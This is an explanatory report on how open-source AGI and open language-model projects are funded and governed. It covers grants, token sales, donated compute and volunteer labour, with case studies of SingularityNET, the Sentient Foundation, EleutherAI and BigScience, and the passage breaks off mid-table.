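# Funding and organisation of open-source artificial general intelligence projects

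## What open-source AGI projects are and how they can be paid for

Open-source artificial general intelligence projects try to build AI with general abilities in public, with code that anyone may download, run and change. University groups, charities, small companies and loose networks of volunteers have started such projects, and some large corporations release part of their work in a similar way. A project that gives its code away cannot easily fund itself by selling it, so its organisers seek grants, donations, customers, investors, buyers of digital tokens, borrowed computers and unpaid work.

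### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can reason and learn across a wide range of domains, whereas narrow AI does one kind of task. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess but could do hardly anything else. Researchers have no agreed test for AGI. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, broadly agreed. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a threshold. In practice, then, an AGI project is one whose members say they are trying to build AGI.

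The Open Source Initiative, which keeps the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers meet this definition if they release a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), its code, and either the training data or enough information about the data. The licences must let anyone use, study, change and share all of this.

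Many companies release only a model's parameters, a practice called open weights. Outsiders can run and adapt an open-weight model but cannot rebuild it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model this way, and a developer at Ant Group who wanted to reproduce R1 told Linåker and colleagues that the datasets and training software were missing. Meta's Llama models come with further conditions. Anyone who publishes an adapted version must keep the Llama name, and the largest users need a special licence.

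Whether a project is community-run is separate from how much it releases. In a community-run project, people outside the sponsoring organisation do a substantial part of the work or make some of the decisions. OLMo, a family of language models from the Seattle nonprofit Ai2, is open but not community-run, because Ai2 publishes the parameters, code and training data but directs the development itself. BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience Workshop, was community-run, with more than 1,000 volunteers taking part, but its licence forbids a list of uses and so does not meet the open-source definition. Among self-declared AGI projects, the British nonprofit Big Mother hopes to build a community of collaborators but shares its code only on request.

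Even in community-run projects, outside contributors rarely control everything. Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects and sorted the projects by who leads them. In a company-led project like Llama, staff make the decisions and outsiders mostly adapt the finished model. A research institute such as Ai2 has much the same authority over its projects, while the institutes in a consortium divide authority by contract. Grassroots projects have a nonprofit or a company as sponsor, and a core group tends to make the final decisions on the most critical work. At SpeakLeash, a Polish foundation, the founders decide how to train the Bielik models, and volunteers build data-collection tools and rate answers.

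Community-run projects also make up a small part of what people use. The researchers first drew their sample from heavily downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. That sample included no community-driven projects, so the researchers had to add them by hand.

### Two families of project

Some AGI projects build cognitive architectures, which are models of how the parts of a mind fit together. These projects combine reasoning, memory and learning components in one design. Examples include Soar, which John Laird leads at the University of Michigan, and OpenCog, the open-source project of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The main expense is usually paying the researchers and programmers who design the components and make them work together.

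Open language-model projects instead train one neural network, with billions of parameters or more, on vast amounts of text. Its abilities come from this training rather than from a design for the parts of a mind. Pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, takes more processing power (compute) than most organisations have. A German consortium used 800,000 hours of chip time, or about 91 years on a single chip, to train Teuken-7B, a fairly small model for the official languages of the European Union.

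Some projects in both families say they are pursuing AGI, but not all do. OpenAI's stated mission is to build safe AGI, according to the website Keep the Future Human. The company long opposed opening its leading models, but in August 2025 it released two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under an open-source licence, as Linåker and colleagues note. The volunteer and public projects have more modest aims. Their developers told Linåker and colleagues that they wanted to reproduce closed models in the open, serve neglected languages or spread access to AI, and building AGI is not among the recorded motives. This report covers them because they build, in public, the kind of system in which the best-funded AGI companies have invested.

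Cognitive architectures are the older family and have had less commercial success. Soar's designers, for example, began work in the early 1980s. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023), which favours the cognitive approach, concedes that after a few decades of work none of these projects has shown enough commercial promise to win wide adoption or much funding. In *AGI Research*, a briefing for investors from the data firm PitchBook, Javaheri (2024) lists language models like GPT-4 among current technologies and cognitive architectures under "emerging and potential approaches".

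### The field as the GCRI surveys found it

The broadest surveys of the field come from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American think tank. Baum (2017) counted 45 active projects in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, and Fitzgerald and colleagues repeated the survey three years later. The researchers used only published information (papers, project websites and press articles). They classified each project by type of institution, availability of code, military connections, country, stated goals, engagement with safety, and size. They counted a project as active if it had shown any sign of activity, even a blog post, in the previous three years.

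Researchers found 72 AGI projects active in 2020. Private corporations housed 39 of them, at least in part, and universities housed 15. Anyone could download code from 33 projects, another five shared it on request, and 34 offered none. The smallest projects were hobbies that took less than one person's full working time, while the largest had more than 100 full-time staff. Thirty projects were in the smallest size class, with roughly five full-time people or fewer. Only four were in the largest, with about 50 or more: OpenAI, DeepMind, and two brain-simulation projects in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The researchers did not tabulate budgets, which projects often keep private.

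Calling about half of the projects open somewhat overstates the case, because the survey counted a project as having open code if it offered any AGI-related code for download, however small a part of the whole and under any licence. In the survey, 11 of the 15 university projects offered code, compared with 14 of the 39 in private corporations.

The rise from 45 projects to 72 comes almost entirely from a wider search. For 2020 the researchers added Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and they took suggestions from readers of the first survey. They found 26 of the 39 newly listed projects in these ways, so the old method would have given a total of 46. When they applied the wider search to 2017 as well, the count for that year rose to 70, which implies that the field grew by two projects in three years.

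The same correction removes most of an apparent shift towards private corporations, which housed 11 of the original 45 projects but 32 of the recounted 70. The recount also changed the number of projects with open-source code from 25 of 45 to 32 of 70, and that number then stayed almost level, at 33 of 72. All the totals are lower bounds, since the researchers searched mainly in English and could not find secret projects.

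The 2020 survey is now out of date. Fitzgerald and colleagues gathered most of their data between June and September of that year, two years before ChatGPT. They left out deep-learning projects, which include language models, unless the developers explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. The list therefore includes OpenAI and DeepMind but not EleutherAI, a volunteer language-model group formed in 2020. At the time, Fitzgerald and colleagues could still write that AGI might come from anywhere with enough talent and "modest computing resources".

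The closest thing to a later count is Javaheri's figure of 74 AGI research companies on 1 October 2024. It is not comparable with the earlier count of 72 because it comes from PitchBook, which tracks investment deals. PitchBook's list includes heavily financed firms such as Databricks but is unlikely to include university groups or programmers' hobby projects.

### Who pays, and for what

People tend to underfund anything that everyone can use for free, because each user can leave others to pay. Economists call this the free-rider problem. Infinity Instruct, a dataset released by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is a clear example in open AI. Within three months, outside developers had used it to train more than 130 models. The Academy welcomed this, but it had paid for the data. Linåker and colleagues found that other organisations use free datasets but keep their own private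 because good data takes so long to prepare. Fitzgerald and colleagues cite research showing that small groups often limit free-riding better because their members deal closely with one another, while large groups can do better where total resources matter most. An open project with users around the world can ask many people for money but has few close ties to them.

Those who do pay usually get something that the other users do not, and with it some say over the work.

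| Source | What the payer gets back | Control that usually comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Donations | Progress on a cause; public credit | Little on paper; informal influence, since the donor can stop |
| Research grants | The research that the proposal promised | An agreed plan, fixed roles, reports, sometimes limits on use |
| Commercial contracts | A product or service that works | The customer's specification and deadline; sometimes ownership of the result |
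| Equity (shares in a company) | Part of the profits or of the sale price | Votes, often board seats, and pressure for a return |
| Token sales | A tradable digital unit, to spend on services or resell | Sometimes a vote; as a rule no claim on profits |
| Donated compute | Tests of new hardware, published research, publicity | A limited allocation of machine time, on the provider's terms |
| Volunteer labour | Skills, recognition, a model in one's own language | Choice of task and freedom to leave; seldom the final decision |

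Donors have the least formal power, but they still matter to an institute that depends on them. Linåker and colleagues describe the "soft power" that donors and partners hold over research at institutes like Ai2.

A grant constrains a project more. Ten German organisations built Teuken-7B under a grant agreement that gave each a set role. The technical university in Dresden, for instance, handled evaluation. Public funding also encourages openness. A developer at the National Library of Norway said the library releases whatever the law allows because the government pays for its work. Funders may also rule out some uses, as the European Union did when it restricted the Human Brain Project to civil purposes.

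It is harder to tell whether grants change researchers' aims. Fitzgerald and colleagues found military connections in nine of the 72 projects, mostly research money from agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research funder. Eight of the nine listed advancing knowledge as a goal, and Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that the projects and their host institutions had set the direction more than the militaries had. This is some evidence that military funders interfered little, but it rests on the projects' own public statements, which would be unlikely to show pressure from a funder.

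Contracts can give a project a reason to withhold code. Cyc, which Doug Lenat founded in 1984 to give computers common-sense knowledge, has worked for American defence agencies on subjects such as terrorism analysis. Its owner, Cycorp, offers code on request as a way to attract customers.

Equity investors want a financial return within a certain time. Javaheri describes founders who plan to reach AGI within the timelines of venture capital funds. A project's published goals are a poor guide to whether its investors expect a return. Of 45 projects at for-profit corporations in the 2020 survey, three named profit as a goal and three expressly rejected it. An open release makes it harder for investors to capture the profit from an invention, which economists call low appropriability, so a company that releases its work usually hopes to earn from something related to it. Meta's chief executive,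 Mark Zuckerberg, has said that wider use of Llama makes Llama better. Hugging Face, which coordinated BigScience, used what it learned there to improve its own site and software.

Token sales let a project raise money from the public without selling shares in a company. SingularityNET, an AI marketplace that Goertzel also leads, raised money this way. Buyers may want the token to pay for services, or only because they expect its price to rise. If the project keeps a stock of tokens to spend later, its budget rises and falls with the token's price.

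Without donated compute, a language-model project may be unable to train a model. Providers have their own reasons for giving such in-kind support, which means machine time, staff or services instead of cash. Public supercomputing centres want demanding users who will test and benchmark their machines; the Polish centre Cyfronet supplied the computing for the Bielik models. Cloud companies give research credits, often on condition that the researchers publish openly. Chip and cloud firms may also send engineers to help tune the software to their hardware.

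Volunteers can replace some kinds of spending but not others. More than 3,000 people contributed to Aya, a project of the AI company Cohere's nonprofit arm to cover 101 languages, and many speakers of neglected languages joined because earlier models had left them out. SpeakLeash's community filled in over 60,000 survey responses on toxic text. Pre-training is harder to hand to volunteers. A SpeakLeash developer said that its internal team does most of it because so few people in Poland have the expertise, and EleutherAI rarely receives outside contributions to its training software for a similar reason. Work that volunteers do can also become a paid job later. Masakhane, a grassroots group that works on African languages, decided to hire a community manager because the volunteers who had done the job kept moving on.

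## OpenCog and SingularityNET: from research grants to token sales

Ben Goertzel has spent nearly two decades trying to fund one line of AGI research, using almost every source of money described so far. OpenCog, which he launched in 2008, relied on sponsors, student stipends, grants and contract work. SingularityNET, which he co-founded in 2017, sold tokens to the public, and its foundation took on the development of OpenCog's successor, OpenCog Hyperon.

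### OpenCog's first sponsors

In January 2008, Goertzel's company Novamente released the source code of its private product, the Novamente Cognition Engine, as the basis of OpenCog. The licence lets anyone use and change the code for free, but anyone who offers a modified version over a network must share the changes with its users. By 2017, more than fifty companies, including Huawei and Cisco, were reportedly using OpenCog.

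OpenCog's first outside help came mostly as labour. In 2008 the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a charity now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sponsored several researchers and engineers to work on the project. Google supplied students in 2008 and 2009 through Summer of Code, its programme for open-source software development. Google paid the students directly, so OpenCog itself received very little cash.

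The Singularity Institute later withdrew as sponsor. In October 2010 Goertzel published an essay rejecting the institute's fear that AGI built without a proof of safety would very probably end the human race. By then the institute and the project disagreed about whether work like OpenCog was safe to pursue.

Much of the next support came from Hong Kong, through government grants and research backing from Hong Kong Polytechnic University. In 2011 supporters formed the OpenCog Foundation, which gave the project its own legal entity, and the developers drew up a roadmap to AGI. From 2013 OpenCog also did work for Hanson Robotics, the Hong Kong company that developed the humanoid robot Sophia. Hanson's robots used OpenCog software that included a model of emotions.

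Another donor was the Jeffrey Epstein VI Foundation, the charity of the financier Jeffrey Epstein. In November 2013, five years after Epstein was convicted of sex offences involving a minor, the foundation publicised its support and presented him as a science philanthropist.

Hanson Robotics was hardly an independent customer. *SingularityNET (AGI) ICO Analysis*, a guide for prospective token buyers by Davids, Jedd and Tartakovsky, listed the careers of SingularityNET's team. Goertzel chaired OpenCog and had spent two years as chief scientist of Hanson Robotics. David Hanson, who owned the robotics company, chaired SingularityNET, and the researcher Linas Vepstas had worked for both OpenCog and Hanson Robotics. The contract paid for useful work, but it is weak evidence that a company without these ties would have bought OpenCog's software.

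In 2016 Goertzel tried to raise a larger sum by asking wealthy individuals to donate to AGI research. By his own account the appeal failed. The following year he asked the public for money instead.

### The token sale of December 2017

SingularityNET's founders planned an online marketplace where developers would sell AI services to customers and to one another's programs. Customers would pay in a new token called AGI. The founders hoped that programs trading with each other would eventually combine into a general intelligence. Buying the token was therefore a way to back both a marketplace and an AGI project.

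The founders fixed the supply at one billion tokens, offered half for sale and capped the proceeds at $36 million. If the full half sold for that sum, the average price was 7.2 cents per token. The table applies this price to the division of tokens that Davids and colleagues reported before the sale.

| Recipient | Share | Tokens | Value at 7.2 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | 50% | 500 million | $36.0 million |
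| Reward pool | 20% | 200 million | $14.4 million |
| Founders | 18% | 180 million | $13.0 million |
| SingularityNET Foundation | 8% | 80 million | $5.8 million |
| Campaign supporters | 4% | 40 million | $2.9 million |

The founders and the reward pool were to receive their tokens gradually. This kept 38% of the supply off the market at first and stopped the founders from selling all their tokens as soon as trading began.

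Buyers had to register in advance, and more than 20,000 people signed up to buy a total of $361 million in tokens, ten times the sale's limit. SingularityNET then checked their identities to comply with rules against money laundering, which cut the list to 5,000, and capped how much each person could buy. When the sale opened, these buyers bought every token in less than 60 seconds, according to the company's press release in FinSMEs, *SingularityNET Raises $36 Million in 60 Seconds to Build Next Generation AI* (2017). They paid an average of about $7,200 each.

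The sale was fast in large part because registration had left thousands of approved buyers waiting for a limited supply of tokens. The $361 million overstates the money available because it counts people who had not yet paid, three-quarters of whom did not pass the checks. Even so, demand clearly exceeded supply. The sale took place near the height of the 2017 cryptocurrency boom, when many people bought new tokens hoping to resell them quickly, so it is weak evidence of how many buyers wanted to fund AGI research.

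The result was still a turning point for Goertzel. In a note in *SingularityNET’s Ben Goertzel has a grand vision for the future of AI*, posted soon afterwards, he credited new collaborators and six months of work on publicity, token design and legal questions. He wrote that he had "finally gotten some significant funding behind" his AGI visions.

### What the buyers got

Buyers could spend the token on AI services, sell it, or use it to build a reputation on the marketplace. The original design had two kinds of reputation. A developer could raise the first by committing more tokens to a program, while the second depended on how well the program performed. Taking part in governance required a high score on both, to prevent people from gaining a vote through money alone.

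Like most tokens, this one gave its holders no claim on profits. Davids and colleagues thought it would probably not count as a security under the Howey test, which American courts use to decide whether a sale is an investment contract, but they noted that they were not giving legal advice. The question mattered to buyers because companies that sell securities to the public normally have to publish audited accounts and describe the risks.

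Token sales suited founders who wanted to keep control. SingularityNET raised $36 million from 5,000 people, who got no board seats and could not easily act together.

The token's practical use depended on the marketplace, which grew slowly and was still in beta testing more than six years after the sale. In 2024, SingularityNET's elected Supervisory Council found that the marketplace lagged behind the market and had almost no support in the community. With few services to buy, the main reason to hold the token was the hope that its price would rise.

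### How a token price becomes a budget

Staff expect the same pay every month, whatever happens to the token's price. Suppose the Foundation kept its 80 million tokens and used them to pay salaries of $200,000 a month (an invented figure). If the token fell to a quarter of its average sale price, the same salaries would take four times as many tokens as they would at the average price.

| | Token at 7.2 cents | Token at 1.8 cents |
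|---|---|---|
| Value of 80 million tokens | $5.76 million | $1.44 million |
| Tokens sold each month for salaries | 2.8 million | 11.1 million |
| Time until the tokens run out | 29 months | 7 months |

The research is the same in both columns, but the project has lost almost two years of pay. It also has to sell four times as many tokens each month, and heavy selling pushes the price down further. Paying staff in tokens does not avoid the problem, because most recipients of a project's own token sell it immediately, as the Council observed.

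A rising token price can let the project hire staff that it cannot afford later. One remedy is to sell some tokens for ordinary currency while the price is high, though the sale may unsettle other holders. The Council suggested that SingularityNET study how other blockchain projects had diversified their reserves.

For years, SingularityNET's chief executive and chief financial officer set the Foundation's budget based on their reading of the token price and the market. Since 2023, a group of twelve managers has approved it.

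### The Supervisory Council's account of who decides

SingularityNET's leaders promised to hand decisions to token holders in stages. Under a 2019 plan, holders would vote on minor changes for the first two years and on major ones from the third, with one vote per token. A simple majority would be enough until the fifth year, when major changes would need 65%.

SingularityNET's *Decentralization Blueprint* is the fullest account of what happened instead. The Supervisory Council produced it in 2024 during a seven-month term, with three elected members and a task force that included five Foundation employees. The Council was not neutral, since it had publicly opposed the Foundation over a merger that year. But one of the four main authors worked for the Foundation, so the document's plain facts, such as who holds the keys to a wallet, are hard to dismiss as an opponent's version.

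By then SingularityNET had replaced the original token with one called AGIX and was releasing new tokens every month, in decreasing amounts. The Foundation was to receive 50% of them, and another 30% was for Deep Funding, a grant programme for outside developers. A wallet to keep the token easy to trade and another for loyalty rewards got 5% each. A reputation system and a pool for people who lock up their tokens got 3% each, and 2.5% was for SophiaDAO, a group built around Hanson's robot. The last 1.5% went to the Supervisory Council, which passed a third of it (0.5% of the total) to the Ambassador Program, which pays community members in tokens for tasks such as publicity and translation.

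The community controlled less money than these shares suggest. The Foundation's finance department held the keys to every main wallet, including those for Deep Funding and the Council. It approved individual expenses and could stop most payments immediately. The Ambassadors managed their quarterly allowance themselves from a separate wallet, but the Foundation could end the allowance within about three months. None of these groups could vote with the tokens set aside for them.

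Token holders had approved the split, but in a vote that the Council called advisory. The Council also wrote in the Blueprint that changes to the token allocation require a 65% majority. Both statements can be true if the Foundation chose to observe a threshold that nobody could enforce. Only the Foundation could call a vote, and it also chose the question, the voting method and which wallets qualified. Holders could accept or reject a proposal but could not amend it or propose their own.

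Few token holders took part in the smaller votes, and fewer than 100 people voted in the Council election. Each vote counted in proportion to the voter's tokens, and the Council's members found it unclear how the winners were calculated. They admitted that at their first meeting they had no idea why people had voted for them.

The Foundation's leaders, especially Goertzel, kept control of strategy. The Council described a "charismatic leader model", in which supporters gave money because they shared Goertzel's vision and then let him set the direction. It still objected that no one could stop the Foundation if it changed its purpose from beneficial AGI to profit, and that almost none of the growing development budget went to ethics and safety.

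Outsiders could check some of this because anyone can see token transfers on a public blockchain. The Foundation also published annual financial reports, sometimes late, but no rule required an outside audit of them. Readers also cannot tell from a list of transfers whether the work was worth the money.

### A Deep Funding grant from call to payment

Deep Funding comes closest to the usual idea of a community paying for open AI research. One of its rounds offered more than $1 million for work on OpenCog Hyperon. Under the procedure in force in 2024, a grant passed through these steps:

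1. Deep Funding's managers, two people employed by the Foundation, set the budget for the round and divided it into pools.
2. The Foundation wrote a request for proposals describing the work it wanted, or chose and paid someone else to write it.
3. Teams posted their proposals on a public website.
4. A group of community members removed proposals that did not meet the criteria. The coordinators of a community committee called the Review Circle picked this group.
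5. Token holders rated the remaining proposals, and the ratings decided which teams won.
6. Each winning team signed a contract with the Foundation, which handled legal compliance.
7. The team delivered its work in stages, or milestones, and reported on each. When community reviewers approved a milestone, the Foundation released the payment for it.

A team with a $60,000 grant in four equal milestones would receive $15,000 after the first approval. It would have to fund each stage before being reimbursed, which is easier for an existing company than for a volunteer with rent to pay. But the milestones protect the programme, since a team that disappears after the first stage takes only a quarter of the money.

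The vote used a form of quadratic voting, which reduces the power of large holders. In the standard version, a voter's weight is the square root of the number of tokens they hold, so someone with 10,000 tokens has ten times the weight of someone with 100, rather than a hundred times.

The method works only if each person votes once. The large holder could split 10,000 tokens among 100 wallets, each with a voting weight of 10, for a total of 1,000. Organisers therefore need to check voters' identities, and the Council's list of tools for SingularityNET included a version of quadratic voting that does this.

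Low turnout was a more immediate weakness. About 100 wallets took part in Deep Funding votes, and the Council thought the competing teams were most likely voting among themselves. It proposed that each round should have at least four times as many voters as proposals, so 100 wallets would be enough for at most 25 proposals. Careful voting also took many hours of unpaid reading, so applicants had a much stronger reason to take part than anyone else.

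The Council saw other effects of relying on this small group. Participants recruited people like themselves, so the programme lacked AI specialists. Many teams had little to do with SingularityNET after they received their money. Those that wanted a steady income hoped to join the Foundation's staff, where pay did not depend on winning the next funding round.

The Foundation also kept the main research in-house. Its own developers were building Hyperon, a complete redesign of OpenCog, with an early test version due in the first half of 2024. Deep Funding paid for additions that might prove useful to Hyperon, but the Foundation had never tried to run the core development through grants. Anyone could read the code, but the Foundation's paid staff set the priorities, and the other groups had no say in the core development.

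### The Foundation's reasons for keeping control

The Foundation told the Council that it wanted to hand over the community's wallets eventually, but also wanted to be sure people spent the money responsibly and did good work. The Council's Blueprint gives several practical arguments for this position.

One risk is theft, since the members of a blockchain community who control a shared treasury can divide the tokens among themselves. The Council noted that such raids are common in the industry. Honest groups may still pay for poor work, particularly when the experts who ask for money also judge the results. But reviewers with no stake in the work may not understand it well enough to refuse funding.

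Shared control can also delay payments. Many blockchain wallets require several people to approve each transfer, so contractors may wait for their pay if one signatory is on holiday. Signatories may also take on personal legal liability. A finance department that pays ordinary invoices avoids much of this, and the Council moved its own wallets into the Foundation's payment system during its term.

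The need for secrecy is a further reason, at least for large decisions, because an early leak about a merger could move the token price or break the law. The Council conceded that consulting the community during merger talks may be impractical.

The Council largely agreed with the Foundation on core research. It considered central development appropriate for an organisation at SingularityNET's stage and advised against changing it yet. It objected mainly to the lack of any independent check. The Foundation could keep development centralised and still let an outside body audit the accounts or block an unsafe release.

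The smaller experiments give some support to both sides. The three Council members had to agree unanimously on each other's pay, and they finished their work on time and within budget. The Ambassadors ran their own quarterly budgets through open meetings. But their allowance was so small that existing members had a reason to keep newcomers out, since each new member would reduce everyone else's share.

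### The token merger

The limits of the token holders' power became clear in 2024, when the Foundation agreed to merge its token with those of two other blockchain projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol. Fetch.ai makes software agents that carry out tasks for users, and Ocean Protocol runs a data market. The Foundation argued that the partners had complementary strengths and would reach SingularityNET's goal faster together.

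The leaders negotiated the deal in private and announced it before calling a vote. They also drafted a constitution for the new Artificial Superintelligence Alliance in private and planned to publish it only after the result, so token holders voted without having seen the alliance's rules. The holders approved the deal in April 2024, despite the Council's public dissent. The Council noticed that no Foundation employee openly contradicted the official position during the campaign.

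The merger combined the tokens but left the three organisations separate. Each appointed two people to a joint council, which would decide when to release new tokens. Major changes, such as admitting another member, would need approval from both the joint council and the token holders. SingularityNET's original supporters now shared the vote with people who had bought Fetch.ai or Ocean Protocol tokens and might care little about AGI. The Supervisory Council could not determine how these new voters would affect the way SingularityNET's own funds were divided.

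A shared token also makes each partner's budget depend on what the others do. If one sells a large part of its holdings, the price falls for all three, and the other two can pay for less research. The Ocean Protocol Foundation, one of the original members, announced in October 2025 that it was leaving the alliance.

SingularityNET meanwhile spread its efforts well beyond Hyperon. By 2024 it had helped start 14 other ventures, including a music platform and two longevity companies. The Foundation gave them advice and some in-kind support for launching their own tokens. This repeats the 2017 method on a smaller scale, but the new ventures need not return money to AGI research or even stay connected with SingularityNET.

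### Sentient's grants and investments

The Sentient Foundation, a newer nonprofit, offers money to many open projects instead of raising it for one. In June 2026 it announced a $42 million programme for open-source AGI, which it called one of the largest commitments of its kind. The sum is close to what SingularityNET raised in 2017, but Sentient plans to divide it among researchers, volunteer maintainers and start-ups. Sentient chose the figure as a joke about the "answer to life, the universe and everything" in Douglas Adams's novels, not as an estimate of what AGI research needs.

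*Sentient基金会承诺投入4200万美元，推进开源通用人工智能发展* (2026), the Chinese text of the announcement, divides the programme into grants and investments. Grants go to researchers, independent developers and public-interest projects. With grants, Sentient takes no shares or ownership of the results and places no limits on what the project does later. Start-ups building a business on open-source AI can apply for investment instead, on what Sentient calls standard terms that favour founders. Investors normally receive equity on standard terms.

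Sentient judges applicants on technical ability, openness, long-term potential and their effect on other open projects. It is recruiting an advisory council of experienced open-source developers to help set priorities. It did not announce how much of the $42 million would go to grants, so it is hard to tell whether this is mainly a charity programme or an investment fund.

Sentient's $42M fund sets a low standard of openness. According to Open Source For You's *Sentient Launches $42M Fund To Power Open Source AGI*, applicants need to keep only one critical component open and show that it contributes to the project's adoption or to the wider field. A company could release a useful tool and keep its model private. Sentient's examples of success include DeepSeek, which withholds its training data. The rule will admit more businesses than a strict one would, but the fund will not necessarily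 pay for AI that others can rebuild.

Sentient named Alibaba Cloud, the asset manager Franklin Templeton, Princeton University and the Indian Institute of Science as early supporters. It did not disclose whether any of them had contributed money, or where the $42 million comes from.

Sentient, the company whose technology the Foundation promotes, raised $85 million in 2024 from investors led by Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, Pantera Capital and Framework Ventures. It planned to use a blockchain to pay people who improve AI models (SiliconANGLE, 2024). The investment may have helped fund the Foundation's programme, but this is unproven.

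The company can gain from the Foundation's work even when the Foundation takes no equity. *Why We Were Early Investors in Sentient*, by Hack VC, one of the company's backers, describes the relationship. The Foundation supported ROMA, an open framework for coordinating several AI agents, and ROMA feeds into the GRID, the company's network for directing questions to suitable agents. Grant recipients keep their code, but if it is open the company may use it too, and more open tools make the company's network more valuable. Meta has a similar reason for giving away Llama.

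The Foundation's role has been changing. In February 2026, in a release carried by The Block, it promised to be a neutral steward that would distribute grants and set safety standards. By November, according to a release in International Business Times, *Former Mozilla AI VP and Google Veteran Julie Belião Joins Sentient Foundation* (2026), it was calling itself a research organisation that develops open-source tools and had hired a head of product from Mozilla's AI company. A foundation that builds its own products may compete with the projects that apply to it for money.

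## EleutherAI and BigScience: communities built on donated computing

In 2020 OpenAI described a language model called GPT-3 but kept the model private. Two communities set out to build an equivalent that anyone could download. EleutherAI started as a chat group of volunteers without a budget, while the BigScience Workshop grew out of an invitation to test a French supercomputer. Neither group owned the computers it needed, so what each could build depended on what others would lend.

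### EleutherAI's first models

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI in July 2020 as a server on the chat service Discord. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), a paper by members of the group, describes the early participants as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. They wanted outsiders to be able to study a model like GPT-3 and its dangers.

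The volunteers first released the Pile, about 800 gigabytes of training text, at the end of 2020. They then trained a series of models, with up to 6 billion parameters in 2021 and 20 billion in early 2022. Each was the largest English model of its type that the public could download at the time. The biggest, GPT-NeoX-20B, was still about a ninth the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

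Google supplied most of the computing through its TPU Research Cloud. Researchers accepted onto the programme can use clusters of more than 1,000 of Google's AI chips for free, according to Analytics India Magazine. Google hoped for published research in return. CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency miner that had moved into cloud computing, lent machines in exchange for models its customers could use.

Relying on borrowed machines also limited what the group could build. The volunteers had meant to match GPT-3's size but shelved the plan for technical and financial reasons. Kowatek's *Stability AI, Hugging Face and Canva back new AI research nonprofit*, a reworded copy of a TechCrunch article, links such setbacks to the unpredictability of cloud providers. Besides running out of money, a group that borrows its machines can lose them when the lender's plans change.

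### BigScience and the French supercomputer

BigScience began when an administrator of Jean Zay, a public supercomputer in France, invited Hugging Face to stress-test the machine, an organiser told Linåker and colleagues. Training a large language model is a good stress test because it keeps hundreds of chips busy for months. The test grew into an international volunteer project, and its supporters persuaded the French government to invest in more chips for it.

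Hugging Face first invited 200 to 300 people whose expertise it wanted, then opened the project to anyone interested. More than 1,000 people from 66 countries and over 250 organisations took part. The organisers looked beyond their own contacts for participants, including people who would work on South America.

BigScience's model, BLOOM, has 176 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3 and a size that EleutherAI had given up on reaching. The main training run in 2022 used 384 chips for about 117 days, or roughly 1.08 million chip-hours. A single French public grant provided the machine time, which the organisers valued at about €3 million.

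The grant did not cover the work of organising a thousand people. Between 12 and 45 Hugging Face employees worked on BigScience full-time. If each cost the company €100,000 a year (an invented figure), it spent between €1.2 million and €4.5 million a year on them. Most participants were volunteers, but Hugging Face may have contributed as much in staff time as the French state did.

BigScience also had benefits that the price of the grant does not reflect. The team published its training logs, and a developer at Ai2 valued these and similar logs from Meta for their hundreds of pages on what can go wrong. Some participants took code and techniques with them to the AI companies Mistral and Cohere. Other developers added languages to BLOOM after most of the workshop had ended.

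### How a volunteer group trains a model

At EleutherAI, any participant could propose a project. According to Phang and colleagues, a project usually began when someone read a new paper or noticed a question left over from earlier work, then tried a few small experiments alone. If the results attracted interest, that person recruited other volunteers on Discord. The group had no formal membership, and nearly all its discussions were public, so a newcomer could read a project's whole history before offering to help.

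BigScience instead divided the work among committees. One considered what type of model to build, another dealt with the hardware, and others handled the data. The project had a thousand outside contributors, but they talked on an invitation-only Slack workspace and did not do their research in public.

Once an EleutherAI project had a clear plan, its members could ask for a share of the group's pooled computing. BigScience's volunteers could not request computing time directly, because only Hugging Face dealt with the administrators of the Jean Zay supercomputer.

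Before a large run begins, the team has to choose the model's size, the mix of training text and the software. It usually trains small versions first to compare the options. A mistake in the full run can waste weeks of chip time, and the team has no guarantee that the lender will give it more. A few people therefore tend to make the final choice, even in a large community. At BigScience, Hugging Face's chief science officer made the final decisions.

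During the training run, engineers watch for faulty chips and for signs that the model has stopped learning properly. They save copies of the model at intervals so that they can restart from the last good one. Unlike many of the earlier tasks, this work cannot wait until volunteers have free time.

A released model needs little upkeep, but the software used to train and test it needs continued maintenance because other groups start to rely on it and expect corrections and new features. EleutherAI's core team looks after its two main software libraries and decides which code from volunteers to include.

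Phang and colleagues acknowledged that some volunteers joined a project with enthusiasm but then drifted away, delivered their part late or never delivered it. Working in public also meant that a richer laboratory could pick up an idea on Discord and finish the experiments first. EleutherAI's members decided that the help they gained from openness was worth losing some ideas.

### The Linåker study and its five models

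Linåker and colleagues studied EleutherAI and BigScience alongside 12 other projects. They interviewed developers, usually for 30 to 60 minutes, about how and why people joined the work and who made the decisions. One researcher sorted each transcript into themes and a second checked the result. After ten interviews, the team noticed that no new broad themes were appearing, but it continued to 17 for variety. It then asked the interviewees to check the findings.

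Sorting the projects by who leads them gave the researchers five organisational models.

| Organisational model | Examples | Who decides | How outsiders take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by one company | Meta's Llama; Hugging Face's SmolLM | The company's staff | Mostly by adapting the released model |
| Led by one research institute | Ai2's OLMo; AI Singapore's SEA-LION | The institute, with some influence from partners and donors | Often through formal agreements |
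| Led by several institutes | Teuken-7B | The partners, under a joint agreement | By joining the consortium or adapting the released model |
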